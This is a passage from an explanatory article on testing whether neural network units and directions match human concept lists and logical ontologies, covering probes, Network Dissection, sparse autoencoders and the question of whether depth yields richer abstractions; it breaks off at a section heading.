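# Matching Neural Network Representations to Human Ontologies, and the Role of Depth

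## What it means to match a network's representations to an ontology

Matching a neural network to an ontology means testing whether things inside the trained network correspond to entries in a written set of human concepts, such as a taxonomy, medical vocabulary or database. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, example by example, until the program's outputs come close to the right ones. Engineers choose the examples and the training procedure, but they do not specify which concepts the network should use to get from input to output, and nobody can simply read those concepts off the weights.

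One reason to match a network's representations to an ontology is to explain the network's decisions. *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies* (2017) sketched a way to explain a classifier's decisions using structured background knowledge, reported very preliminary experiments, and proposed extending the idea to groups of units inside the network. Another reason is to check a model against what experts or ordinary people know. Working in the opposite direction from most studies, *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2024) extracts a tree of concepts from a model and suggests comparing the tree with human expectations or with Cyc, a large ontology of common sense. A third reason is to help give AI systems human values. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems must share concepts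 before anyone can try to do this. For example, an instruction to avoid harm does little good if the system's nearest concept to "harm" covers different cases.

"Match" is a plainer term than "alignment" for a measured correspondence between something in a network and a concept in an ontology. "Alignment" commonly means making AI do what people intend, but *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) uses it for the agreement between the internal representations of any two systems, including brains.

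### Layers, units and directions

ResNet-50 is an image classifier with dozens of layers. It takes a photograph as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values for each pixel, and returns a probability for each of 1,000 classes. Roughly, each layer combines numbers from earlier layers using its own weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on the result. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) lists the output of the last block of layers as a grid of 7 by 7 positions, with 2,048 numbers at each. Averaging over the positions gives a single vector of 2,048 numbers, which is a representation of the photograph. A representation is what one layer produces for one input, so the same photograph has a different representation at every layer.

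Each coordinate of the vector corresponds to one unit. In an image network like this one, a unit is a convolutional channel, a pattern detector that the network applies at every position in the image. In other networks, it is a single artificial neuron. The number a unit produces for a given input is its activation.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, reports that a single unit often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. This makes it harder to match units to concepts one to one. A popular explanation is that networks encode more concepts than they have units, so some units must represent more than one concept. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, since mixed units can also arise when there are enough units for each concept to have its own.

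Researchers look for directions as well as units. A direction is a weighted combination of units. Suppose a layer had two units, with activations 3 and 1 for some photograph, and the direction for "dog" had weights 0.6 and 0.8. The photograph's score for "dog" would be 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. The combination may detect dogs well even if neither unit does alone. A direction that works for dogs in photographs may not work for dogs in drawings. Parallelism measures how similar the "dog" direction for photographs is to the one for drawings, using the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the two directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Some papers call this quantity "abstraction", which can be confused with the ordinary sense of the word.

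### What counts as an ontology

An ontology is a set of concepts that people have specified, together with any relations between them. The simplest form is a list of concepts without relations, such as "red", "striped", "wheel" and "lamp". A hierarchy also records which concepts are kinds of others, for example, that a borzoi is a dog and a dog is an animal. Logical axioms add rules. *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (2023) gives the example of a database that holds the fact CapitalOf(Canada, Ottawa) and the rule that if CapitalOf(x, y) then LocatedIn(y, x). It follows that Ottawa is in Canada.

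An ontology with more structure puts more conditions on a match. If the ontology is a list, a researcher can test each concept separately. If it is a hierarchy, a network could have good detectors for "dog" and "cat" and still fail to match because its detector for "animal" does not respond to dogs. If it includes axioms, the representations found in the network must satisfy those too.

An ontology may not cover everything a network has learned. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across different instances. Under this definition, a network may have some concepts with no natural human description, and a test that starts from a human list will not find them.

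### Ways of testing for a match

The most direct method compares single units with labels. A researcher takes images that people have annotated with concepts, runs them through the network and records when each unit is most active. If a unit's high activations coincide with lamps, the unit gets the label "lamp". Bau and colleagues used this method, called Network Dissection, to label the units of image classifiers. *Coupling Visual Semantics of Artificial Neural Networks and Human Brain Function* (2022) later drew on the same idea to relate units to activity in the brain. The method can show that a unit responds to lamps more than to the other concepts on the list, but the label is only the best one available. It can also miss a concept that the network spreads over many units. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a philosophical paper, grants that networks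 probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones, but finds very weak evidence that single units represent the human ones.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from a layer's representation whether a concept is present, while the network stays fixed. It can use all the layer's units at once. A linear probe only computes a score along one direction for each concept and compares the scores. Nonlinear probes can combine the units in more complicated ways.

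Alain and Bengio named linear probes and compared them to thermometers, placed at many points in a network to take readings without disturbing it. They put a probe after each of ResNet-50's 16 residual blocks and trained it to predict the image's class. A probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error was 94% after the first block and fell at nearly every step to 31% after the last. A second network, Inception v3, showed the same trend. This regularity surprised them because training directly pushes only the final layer to make the classes linearly separable.

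The result looks paradoxical because a layer can only keep or lose the information about the image that it receives from the previous layer. Alain and Bengio explain that later layers hold less information, but in a form that a simple classifier can use. However, their probes predicted the classes that the network had learned to output, not concepts from a separate ontology, so the curve shows the network's progress towards its own output. They also found that untrained layers with random weights cut a probe's error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%, which is a reason not to read too much into a successful probe.

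Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this problem. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, using 45 tags, from the representations of ELMo, a language model. Then they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those. The random tags have no basis in the language, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real tags, but it made the probe much better at memorising the random ones. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer.

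The choice between accuracy and selectivity can also change which layer appears to represent parts of speech better. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0).

Even a selective probe shows only that a concept can be read from a network's representations. Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, that the network may not use that information. He cites experiments by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained models on data in which a linguistic property never varied, so knowing it could not help with the task. Probes could still recover the property. A probe's failure is also hard to interpret, since the concept may be present in a form the probe cannot detect. Belinkov also notes that researchers must choose the concepts in advance, which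 can bias their conclusions.

To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers intervene: they change the representation and watch the output. One common method removes whatever lies along the concept's direction. If h is the representation and w the direction, the edited version is

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

In the two-unit example, this turns (3, 1) into (1.44, −1.08), and the score for "dog" drops from 2.6 to zero. The network then continues from the edited numbers. If it gets worse at recognising dogs, it was probably using the removed information. Another method, activation patching, takes the part of one input's representation that lies along the direction, copies it into another input's representation, and checks whether the output changes accordingly.

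Experiments that edit a network's representations have had mixed results. In Belinkov's account, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a language model's representations and improved its performance on sentences that test whether verbs agree with their subjects. Elazar and colleagues removed properties that probes could read very well, and found that the model's performance did not always drop much. Neither result shows conclusively whether a model uses the edited concept. An edit can accidentally damage neighbouring concepts, and if performance doesn't change, the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

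Sparse autoencoders learn features before anyone labels them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates each representation as a weighted sum of a few features from a learned dictionary. In symbols, h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the features and the entries of z are their weights. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. The dictionary has more features than the layer has units, often several times more. After training, a person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate a feature most and writes a label for it, which researchers can then compare with an ontology.

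This can turn up concepts that nobody thought to list. But several of the known faults, which Barez and colleagues catalogue, are just the kind that would spoil a comparison with a hierarchy:

- A general feature may stay inactive where it should respond, because a more specific one has absorbed part of its direction. A feature for "starts with S" can miss the word "short" when "short" has a feature of its own.
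- A larger dictionary can split one feature into several, so how fine the concepts look depends partly on a size that the researcher picked.
- Two runs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half their features.

The labels are also human judgements. Someone who calls a feature a "borzoi detector" is choosing among descriptions that might fit equally well, and researchers still need to intervene on the feature before they can say that the network uses it.

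### The depth hypothesis

The idea that depth matters here is older than most of the tests. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, give two arguments for networks with many layers. The first is that depth lets a network re-use features. Later layers can combine the same low-level feature in many ways, and the number of paths through a network can grow exponentially with its depth. For some families of functions, a deep network therefore needs exponentially fewer parts than one that is too shallow. The second argument is that depth helps a network represent abstract concepts. They assume that the concepts useful for describing the world form a hierarchy, with the more abstract ones defined in terms of the less abstract, and a stack of layers can build them up in that order. Abstract concepts also still apply after most small changes in the input, as a dog is still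 a dog when it turns its head. Detecting them takes a highly nonlinear function of the pixels, so the layers must be nonlinear, since any stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer.

In the same year, Bengio (2012), in *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima*, proposed a "Deep Abstractions Hypothesis" that deeper computations in brains represent higher-level abstractions. His examples progress from edges, which one layer of neurons can detect, through corners and simple shapes to "human" and finally to "Riemann integral". The hypothesis is somewhat circular, because Bengio defines a high-level abstraction as a concept that only a deep structure could compute efficiently. Experiments could still test whether the concepts that people call abstract are the ones that need depth. Bengio also acknowledged that adding layers often made results worse in experiments of the time, because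 deeper networks were harder to train.

Neither argument implies that a network's abstractions will match those in a human ontology. That requires a further assumption, which Bengio and colleagues come close to making when they suggest that people give categories names because the data really do fall into clusters. If so, a network trained on the same data might well find the same clusters. According to the philosophical critique of 2023, however, human concepts may not be so natural that every good predictor has to arrive at them.

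People who say that depth yields richer abstractions can mean at least three things. One is that later layers in a network are more abstract than earlier ones. Alain and Bengio's curve is evidence for roughly this claim, subject to the reservation about whose classes they probed.

They may instead mean network depth, in which case the claim is that networks with more layers match more concepts. Testing this requires comparing networks of different depths, ideally trained on the same data, because readings from a single network are not enough, however regular they are. Layer counts can also be misleading. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network with a shortcut around the first half, and their probes found no useful signal passing through the skipped half.

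The claim may instead be that deeper networks rely more on the concepts they represent. Probe accuracy doesn't measure this reliance. A shallow network and a deep one could have the same probe accuracy on every concept in an ontology, but removing a concept might change the outputs of only one of them.

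## Image classifiers and a labelled dictionary of visual concepts

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues counted the human concepts that single units match in several well-known image classifiers, then compared the classifiers by this count. The comparison was an early test of the idea that networks with more layers match more concepts.

### Broden and the overlap score

The ontology in this test is a plain list of 1,197 visual concepts. Bau and colleagues made it by merging five existing collections of labelled images into one dataset, Broden (short for "broadly and densely labelled"). The concepts are scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. For most of them, the labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images, and a program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names.

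Merging the collections into Broden removed some structure. For example, one source has the label "left front cat leg", but in Broden a black pixel with that label counts as "cat", as "leg" and as "black", and nothing records that the leg is part of the cat. So a network can match Broden well without representing any of the relations that a hierarchy or a set of axioms would specify.

To score a unit, Bau and colleagues run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation at each position. They set the unit's threshold at the value that its activations exceed in only 0.5% of positions across the whole dataset. Then they enlarge the unit's coarse activation map to the size of the image and keep the region above the threshold. Call this region M, and call the region labelled with some concept L. The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

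IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The sums include all images with the relevant type of label, such as texture labels if the concept is a texture. Suppose a unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels, the concept covers 1,500, and they overlap on 300. Together they cover 1,000 + 1,500 − 300 = 2,200 pixels, so the score is 300/2,200 ≈ 0.14, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

A unit counts as a detector if its best score is above 0.04, and it takes the label of the concept with that score. Several units often detect the same concept, so Bau and colleagues summarise a layer by its number of "unique detectors", the number of different concepts its units detect.

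A cut-off of 0.04 is low. If a unit and a concept covered equal areas, an overlap of 8% of either area would be enough for a match. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* objects that nobody explained the choice, and that even the best examples shown score only about 0.3. It adds that in ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit, while up to 37 units match "airplane".

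However, the scores are low partly because of how they are calculated. If a unit's region covers 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 5%, the score cannot exceed 0.1, even when every pixel in the unit's region falls within the concept. Loosening the activation threshold doesn't help much. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) tried it in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the study, and found that more units were then given generic labels such as colours. One unit that responded most strongly to horses and another that did so to paintings were both labelled as detectors of brown. Bau and colleagues report that moving the 0.04 cut-off changes the number of detectors but leaves the ranking of the networks stable.

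### Colours in early layers, objects in later ones

Bau and colleagues checked their labels against human judgement on AlexNet, a classifier with five convolutional layers, which they had trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. They used only the units that people in an earlier study had been able to describe. For each unit, new raters saw 15 images with the most activating patches highlighted, and said whether a phrase described most of the patches. They rated both the earlier human descriptions and the automatic labels.

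| Layer | Units people could describe | Human descriptions approved | Automatic labels approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels are best in the last layer, where they still score 20 points below the human labels. Bau and colleagues blame the poor result in the first layer on Broden, which has too few colours and textures to describe what that layer's units respond to.

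The kinds of concepts that units respond to also change from layer to layer. In the breakdown by Zhou and colleagues, 36 of the 57 describable units in the first layer respond to colours, 19 to textures and only 2 to objects. In the last layer, 114 of the 194 respond to objects and 12 to colours. Much of this change happens by the third layer, which already has 109 object units. Zhou and colleagues also found more object and scene detectors in the higher layers of the other architectures.

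This is better evidence for the layer-order reading of the depth hypothesis than Alain and Bengio's curve, because most Broden concepts are not classes the network learned to output. But a layer's distance from the pixels seems to predict abstraction better than its place in the sequence. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) dissected a network of 15 convolutional layers that generates pictures of kitchens from random numbers, and found the most object and part detectors in the middle layers. A generator outputs pixels, so its last layers deal with fine visual detail, as a classifier's first layers do.

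### Rotating the units

Before 2017, researchers had good reason to distrust labels on single units, because Szegedy and colleagues had reported that individual units were no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. If so, finding a "lamp" unit would have revealed little about how the network organises its concepts, since almost any combination of units would also have matched some concept.

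Bau and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating the representation in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. This replaced the layer's 256 units with 256 new ones, each a weighted combination of all the old ones. If f(x) is the original representation of an image x, the new one is r = Q f(x), where Q is the rotation. With only two units, a 45-degree rotation would turn the activations (3, 1) into (1.4, 2.8). The vector keeps its length, and rotating back recovers the original exactly. So if g is the rest of the network, g(Qᵀr) gives the same output as before for every image.

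The fully rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors, and the count fell steadily as the rotation grew. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the count dropped in both. To check that a network can learn from rotated units, they also froze AlexNet's lower layers and retrained the upper ones from scratch. Accuracy was 51.7% with rotation and 51.9% without.

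The real units match far more concepts than the rotated units do, so training must have aligned some concepts with individual units. The comparison is needed because, with 1,197 concepts to choose from and such a low cut-off, any 256 directions might match many concepts by chance. The rotated units show how many matches to expect from arbitrary directions in the same representation, much as Hewitt and Liang's random tags show how well a probe can do by memorising.

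The two versions of AlexNet compute the same function and hold the same information, yet one has five times as many unique detectors as the other. If one architecture has a lower count than another, it may therefore lack the concepts, or it may only encode them along directions that do not correspond to individual units. Counting units alone cannot distinguish these cases.

Random directions are also a weak baseline. Later researchers have looked for better directions, for instance with sparse autoencoders. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) learn directions from unlabelled images and use Network Dissection only afterwards, to name them. Their directions often scored substantially better than those from standard methods of breaking a representation into components.

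They also argue that each concept needs two directions, one for reading it and one for writing it. Suppose a layer has two units, a concept adds to the first unit only, and some unrelated influence adds equally to both. Subtracting the second activation from the first cancels the unrelated influence, so the direction for reading the concept is (1, −1). But the direction for adding more of the concept is (1, 0), because moving along (1, −1) would also change the second unit, which the concept does not affect.

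### Do deeper networks match more concepts?

Bau and colleagues compared the last convolutional layer of four architectures and found the most unique detectors in ResNet, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They concluded that "deeper architectures appear to allow greater interpretability."

The ranking follows depth only loosely. AlexNet has 8 layers, VGG-16 has 16, GoogLeNet has 22 and the ResNet in the comparison has 152, yet VGG-16 ranked above GoogLeNet. Zhou and colleagues added DenseNet-161, which came second to ResNet-152 despite having more layers. The deeper network still ranks higher in eight of the ten pairs these five networks form. But the networks also differ in many other ways, including how their layers connect.

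The layers that Bau and colleagues measured differ in width. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 units, VGG-16's has 512 and ResNet-152's has 2,048. A layer with more units has more chances to match a concept, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that counting unique detectors may favour large networks. When they divided that number by the number of units, VGG had the highest ratio.

Bau and colleagues also tested width directly. They tripled AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 units to 768 and replaced the fully connected layers after it with a simple averaging step. The new network had no extra convolutional layers and was about half a point less accurate, but it had many more unique detectors, so a network can gain detectors without getting deeper. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and then 2,048 units, brought no significant increase. This is some evidence in favour of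 depth, because it suggests that width alone would not have brought AlexNet to ResNet's level. Width cannot explain VGG-16's lead over GoogLeNet either, because GoogLeNet's last layer is wider.

Training mattered as well, even with the architecture fixed:

- Networks trained to recognise scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained to recognise objects. Bau and colleagues suggest that this is because a scene is made up of many objects, so it helps to detect them.
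- AlexNets trained without human labels, on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from images, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One that learned to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because it never saw colour in its input.
- Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, cut the count considerably while accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspect that it makes it easier for the network to rotate its representation away from the units.
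- Starting from different random weights made little difference.

Other researchers have since increased the number of unique detectors without changing the depth. In *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), they trained a 34-layer ResNet with a constraint that makes its channels less redundant. It had more unique detectors than an ordinary 34-layer ResNet at every layer tested.

A controlled test of depth would compare networks that differ only in their number of layers. They would share the same training images, task, normalization and number of units in the measured layer. That layer's activation maps would also need the same resolution, because a coarse map limits how closely a unit can follow an object's outline. Each depth would need several training runs. Researchers would have to score the best directions they could find as well as individual units, to distinguish networks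 that lack a concept from networks that encode it across several units. Bau and colleagues did none of this for depth, so their ranking is suggestive at most.

Studies that ask people to interpret units directly give less evidence that depth makes units easier to interpret. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested 767 units from nine models, including GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, a wider ResNet-50 and the 201-layer DenseNet-201. Participants saw images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new images activates it more. With natural images as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every model, and no model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. A layer's position within its network was also mostly a poor predictor of how easy its units were to interpret,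 except in two models trained on 400 million images, where later layers were easier.

This does not contradict the 2017 ranking, because the two studies measure different things. One network may have detectors for many more concepts than another while its average unit is no easier to understand. The 80% figure also makes the models look more interpretable than they are, since performance dropped sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the most extreme test images with slightly less extreme ones.

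Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a further problem with that task. They reran it with example images that gave almost no information about the unit, so participants should have had to guess. Participants still scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, apparently by working out what the unit did not represent. ResNet-50 had scored higher in the original study, 83% to 80%, but the transformer's score was further above its baseline.

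Colin and colleagues also criticise Network Dissection for equating a match to Broden with being understandable to people. In their test, people saw examples of what activates a feature and clicked where they thought it would respond in a new image. Across six vision transformers, people's success did not correlate significantly with a model's accuracy on any task examined. It correlated (0.84) with how closely the model's representation of broad similarities between things matched people's judgements, but agreement on finer distinctions made no significant difference. A match to broad human categories may therefore make features easier to understand, though this evidence comes from only six models.

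### Whether the network uses its detectors

A high IoU, like a successful probe, doesn't show whether the network uses the concept. The 2020 study by Bau and colleagues tested this by switching off units in a VGG-16 network that the creators of the Places365 dataset had trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. To label the units, they replaced human annotations with a segmentation model, a network that marks which pixels belong to which object. The model covered 1,825 concepts. They also used the top 1% of activations instead of the top 0.5%.

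The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Unit 150 responded to airplanes, although the training labels were only for scenes, such as "airfield" and "hangar", and did not include "airplane". Its IoU was 0.09, but a simple threshold on its activation separated airliners and warplanes from the other classes of ImageNet, a different dataset, with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. A unit with a low IoU can therefore still be a useful detector, which weakens the objection that IoU scores are low.

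For the class "ski resort", Bau and colleagues switched off each unit in turn to find the ones that mattered most. The top four detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The main test was to tell ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing would give 50%:

| Units left in the last convolutional layer | Accuracy on "ski resort" |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% |
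| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Removing the 20 most important units barely changed accuracy over all 365 classes, which fell from 53.3% to 52.6%. The pattern held for other scenes, where removing each class's top 20 units reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average. Units that were important to many classes also tended to match concepts better.

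These results are much stronger than those of the earlier experiment cited in the philosophical critique, where removing units reduced a class's performance by about 8% on average. But they don't fully answer the critique, which is about whether the units labelled with a concept play that concept's role. Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units for their effect on the class, regardless of their labels, and nobody removed all the snow units to see whether the network stopped taking account of snow.

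An experiment on a generator that draws churches tested more directly whether a unit's label predicts what the unit does, because the units were chosen by label. Removing the 20 units that best matched "tree" cut the area of trees in the pictures by 53.3%. Other objects stayed in place, and the generator filled in the walls that the trees had hidden. Turning on 20 "door" units added doors to buildings but hardly ever to the sky or to trees. The "tree" label therefore predicted what those units do, although nearly half of the tree area remained. None of these experiments varied a network's depth, so they don't show whether deeper networks use their concepts more.

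### Concepts missing from the list

Bau and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives a low score to a unit that matches a concept absent from Broden, however clear the concept is to people. Zhou and colleagues give "the corner of a room" as an example, and add that a concept can also be too specific for the list. A unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools would score poorly on "chair" and might not count as a detector.

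In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) let the user write the list of concepts. An open-vocabulary segmentation model, which can look for any object described in words, then marks where each concept appears in the images. Their method builds on one by Mu and Andreas that labels a unit with a short logical formula, such as "(cat AND white) OR dog", instead of a single concept. A program searches for the formula of up to three concepts with the highest IoU, separately for five ranges of the unit's activation, because a unit may respond weakly to one thing and strongly to another.

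La Rosa and Gilpin first compared human and machine annotations on 512 units of an 18-layer ResNet. They used the same images and the same list of concept names for both, so the annotations differed only in whether people or a model had marked the regions. The average IoU scores were close. In the highest activation range, for example, they were 0.070 with human annotations and 0.079 with the model's. But the explanations often named different concepts. From the lowest activation range to the highest, the two sets of explanations shared 86%, 91%, 82%, 70% and 56% of their labels.

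Nearly half of the labels for units' strongest responses depended on who drew the regions. Some differences were trivial, as when a unit's label changed from "CD player" to "video player". La Rosa and Gilpin tried to merge such pairs under a more general term from WordNet, a large hierarchy of English words, but this resolved only 4% of the concepts. In other cases, the unit seemed to respond to a visual pattern that had no name on the list, so it got a different, poorly fitting label in each version. A unit's label is therefore less certain than its score suggests, since a different label may fit about as well.

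Choosing concepts freely helps most when no suitable annotations exist. La Rosa and Gilpin examined a network that identifies bird species. With ADE20K, an annotated collection of everyday scenes, the best-matching concepts for the network's units included "pool table" and "car", which are unrelated to identifying birds. With photographs of birds and a list of species, colours and body parts, the IoU in the highest activation range rose from 0.052 to 0.077. In a study with 100 participants, the relevance of the explanations rose from 1.51 to 4.30 on a five-point scale.

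Users can also add concepts after seeing the first results. One unit in the ResNet was first labelled with words for brand names. When La Rosa and Gilpin added concepts such as "window shop", the label changed and its IoU rose. They argue that adding concepts is safe because the search discards any that fit worse than the old ones. But a search that keeps the best fit will rarely score lower when it has more concepts to choose from, so a rise in IoU is weak evidence that the new label is right. Scoring a random rotation of the units with the same enlarged list would show how much of the rise comes from having more concepts to try.

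## Drawings of trains and a logical ontology

Broden is a list of concepts without relations between them, so a network can match it only one concept at a time. If an ontology has logical axioms, a computer can also check whether the concepts found in a network imply the network's output. *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI* (de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, 2021) did this for three image classifiers in an experiment on drawings of trains.

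The drawings are modelled on a machine-learning puzzle from 1977. The trains differ in the number and length of their wagons, in their wheels and walls, and in the geometric shapes inside the wagons. The backgrounds are fragments of other images, and some pixels are missing.

There are three types of train, A, B and C, with somewhat arbitrary definitions. For example, a train is type B if it has a long wagon with a circle inside, or two wagons with circles inside. A long train is also type B if at least two of its wagons contain other shapes. A train is long if it has two long wagons, or three wagons of any length.

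Each classifier learned to recognise one type of train from 25,000 drawings and reached about 99% accuracy on 10,000 new ones. In training, it received only a label for whether each drawing showed that type, without the ontology or any labels for wagons and shapes.

### Axioms, facts and relevant concepts

For the ontology, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite chose concepts that people would naturally use to describe the trains. A passenger car is a wagon with at least one circle inside, a freight wagon contains shapes other than circles, and a reinforced car has two walls on each side. They wrote the axioms in a description logic, one of a family of formal languages designed to let computers draw conclusions efficiently. Four of the axioms are:

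- TypeB ≡ PassengerTrain ⊔ LongFreightTrain. A train is of type B exactly when it is a passenger train or a long freight train.
- LongFreightTrain ≡ LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain. A long freight train is a train that is both long and a freight train.
- (≥ 2 has.FreightWagon) ⊑ FreightTrain. Anything with at least two freight wagons is a freight train.
- ∃has.ReinforcedCar ⊓ ∃has.PassengerCar ⊑ WarTrain. Anything with a reinforced car and a passenger car is a war train.

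The sign ≡ means that the implication holds in both directions, while ⊑ means that it holds only from left to right. A computer can conclude from the third axiom that a train with two freight wagons is a freight train, but not that every freight train has two freight wagons.

General axioms like these make up an ontology's TBox, and facts about individuals make up its ABox. *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* (Confalonieri and Guizzardi, 2023) gives a university example in which the TBox contains the rule that every researcher has a PhD and the ABox contains the fact that Bob is a researcher. In the train experiment, all images share the same TBox, but each image has its own ABox.

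The main hypothesis was that a network's activations should reveal the concepts that are relevant to its task. The definition of relevance uses only the ontology. A concept C₁ is relevant to a concept C₂, given a TBox T, if there is some set A of simple facts for which all three of these conditions hold:

(T, A) ⊭ C₂(x)

(T, A ∪ {C₁(x)}) ⊨ C₂(x)

(T, A ∪ {C₁(x)}) ⊭ ⊥

The symbol ⊨ means "entails", ⊭ means "does not entail", and ⊥ is a contradiction. The facts in A must not be enough to prove that x is a C₂, but they must be enough once we add the fact that x is a C₁. The third condition rules out contradictory facts, from which anything follows. "Freight train", for example, is relevant to type B. If A contains only the fact that x is a long train, x could be of more than one type, but if x is also a freight train, it must be of type B. Whether a train has a car with an open roof is not relevant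 to any of the three types.

### Reading the concepts with mapping networks

A mapping network is a small probe that predicts one concept from a classifier's activations. In this experiment, its input was all the activations entering or produced in the classifier's last, fully connected layers, about 10,500 numbers per image. It was either a single neuron, which amounts to a linear probe, or a nonlinear network with layers of 10, 5 and 1 neurons. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite allowed nonlinear probes because they expected linear ones to be too weak for many human concepts. But a nonlinear probe can hide a poor choice of concepts, as one did in later work on the board game Othello.

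They tried to extract 11 concepts from each of the three classifiers, using 800 labelled images for training, 200 for validation and 1,000 for testing. They repeated each experiment 20 times and averaged the results. Accuracy was typically highest for relevant concepts and lowest for irrelevant ones. For the four best relevant concepts in each classifier, accuracy ranged from 93.7% to 99.5%, where guessing would give 50%. They could not extract the open-roof car from any classifier.

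There were exceptions in both directions. "Has a long wagon" is relevant to type B but was harder to extract from the type B classifier than other relevant concepts. The explanation offered is that the classifier did not need it, because it had already learned "long train" and "passenger train". "Long train" is irrelevant to type C but could be extracted from the type C classifier, probably because most type C trains in the data were long. Both explanations are plausible, but they came after the results. The second also shows a limit of defining relevance by the axioms, since a network can learn any regularity in its training data.

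Next, they compared the mapping networks with convolutional networks trained from scratch to recognise the same concepts directly in the drawings. For each concept and amount of data, they used whichever of 22 convolutional designs did best on validation data. The mapping networks were usually more accurate, especially with few examples, so the classifiers had turned the pixels into a form from which these concepts are easier to learn. A classifier can do this without having learned the concepts themselves. One trained on 25,000 drawings will probably have useful detectors for circles and walls, and a mapping network might be able to assemble "passenger car" from them.

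de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite used an occlusion test to check whether the mapping networks responded to the right parts of the image. They moved a grey square across each drawing and recorded how the mapping network's output changed. For a train with one passenger car, the output for "has a passenger car" fell when the square covered that car. For a train with two long wagons, the output for "has a long wagon" fell only when the square partly covered both, which is correct because one visible long wagon is enough. They made 1,200 maps of these changes, using 12 mapping networks and 100 images, and could make sense of 94% of them. They judged the maps themselves, knowing which concept each map was for, so the figure may be somewhat too high.

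Finally, they looked for the activations that each concept needs, using a procedure called Input Reduce. It starts at the classifier's last layer and works back towards the input. At each layer, it adds that layer's activations to the best set found so far, trains a mapping network on them, removes the least useful 20%, and repeats. It keeps a smaller set whenever accuracy is at least as high as before, and stops when a layer brings no improvement. On average, the final sets contained about 5% of the original activations, but the average hides large differences:

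| Classifier | Concept | Accuracy with all activations | Activations kept | Accuracy with those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Empty train | 99.4% | 2 | 99.4% |
| A | War train | 97.2% | 4 | 99.3% |
| C | Mixed train | 94.8% | 14 | 97.5% |
| B | Long train | 96.7% | 534 | 97.0% |
| B | Passenger train | 94.9% | 1,107 | 94.3% |
| B | Has a freight wagon | 96.8% | 2,374 | 96.3% |

Six of the 12 concepts needed 14 activations or fewer, and the other six, including all four from the type B classifier, needed between 453 and 2,374. "Empty train" almost matches individual units, as in Network Dissection, while "passenger train" seems to be spread across many. The procedure is not a good guide to the depth at which a concept appears, because it starts at the output and may stop before reaching the early layers.

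### From concepts to a justification

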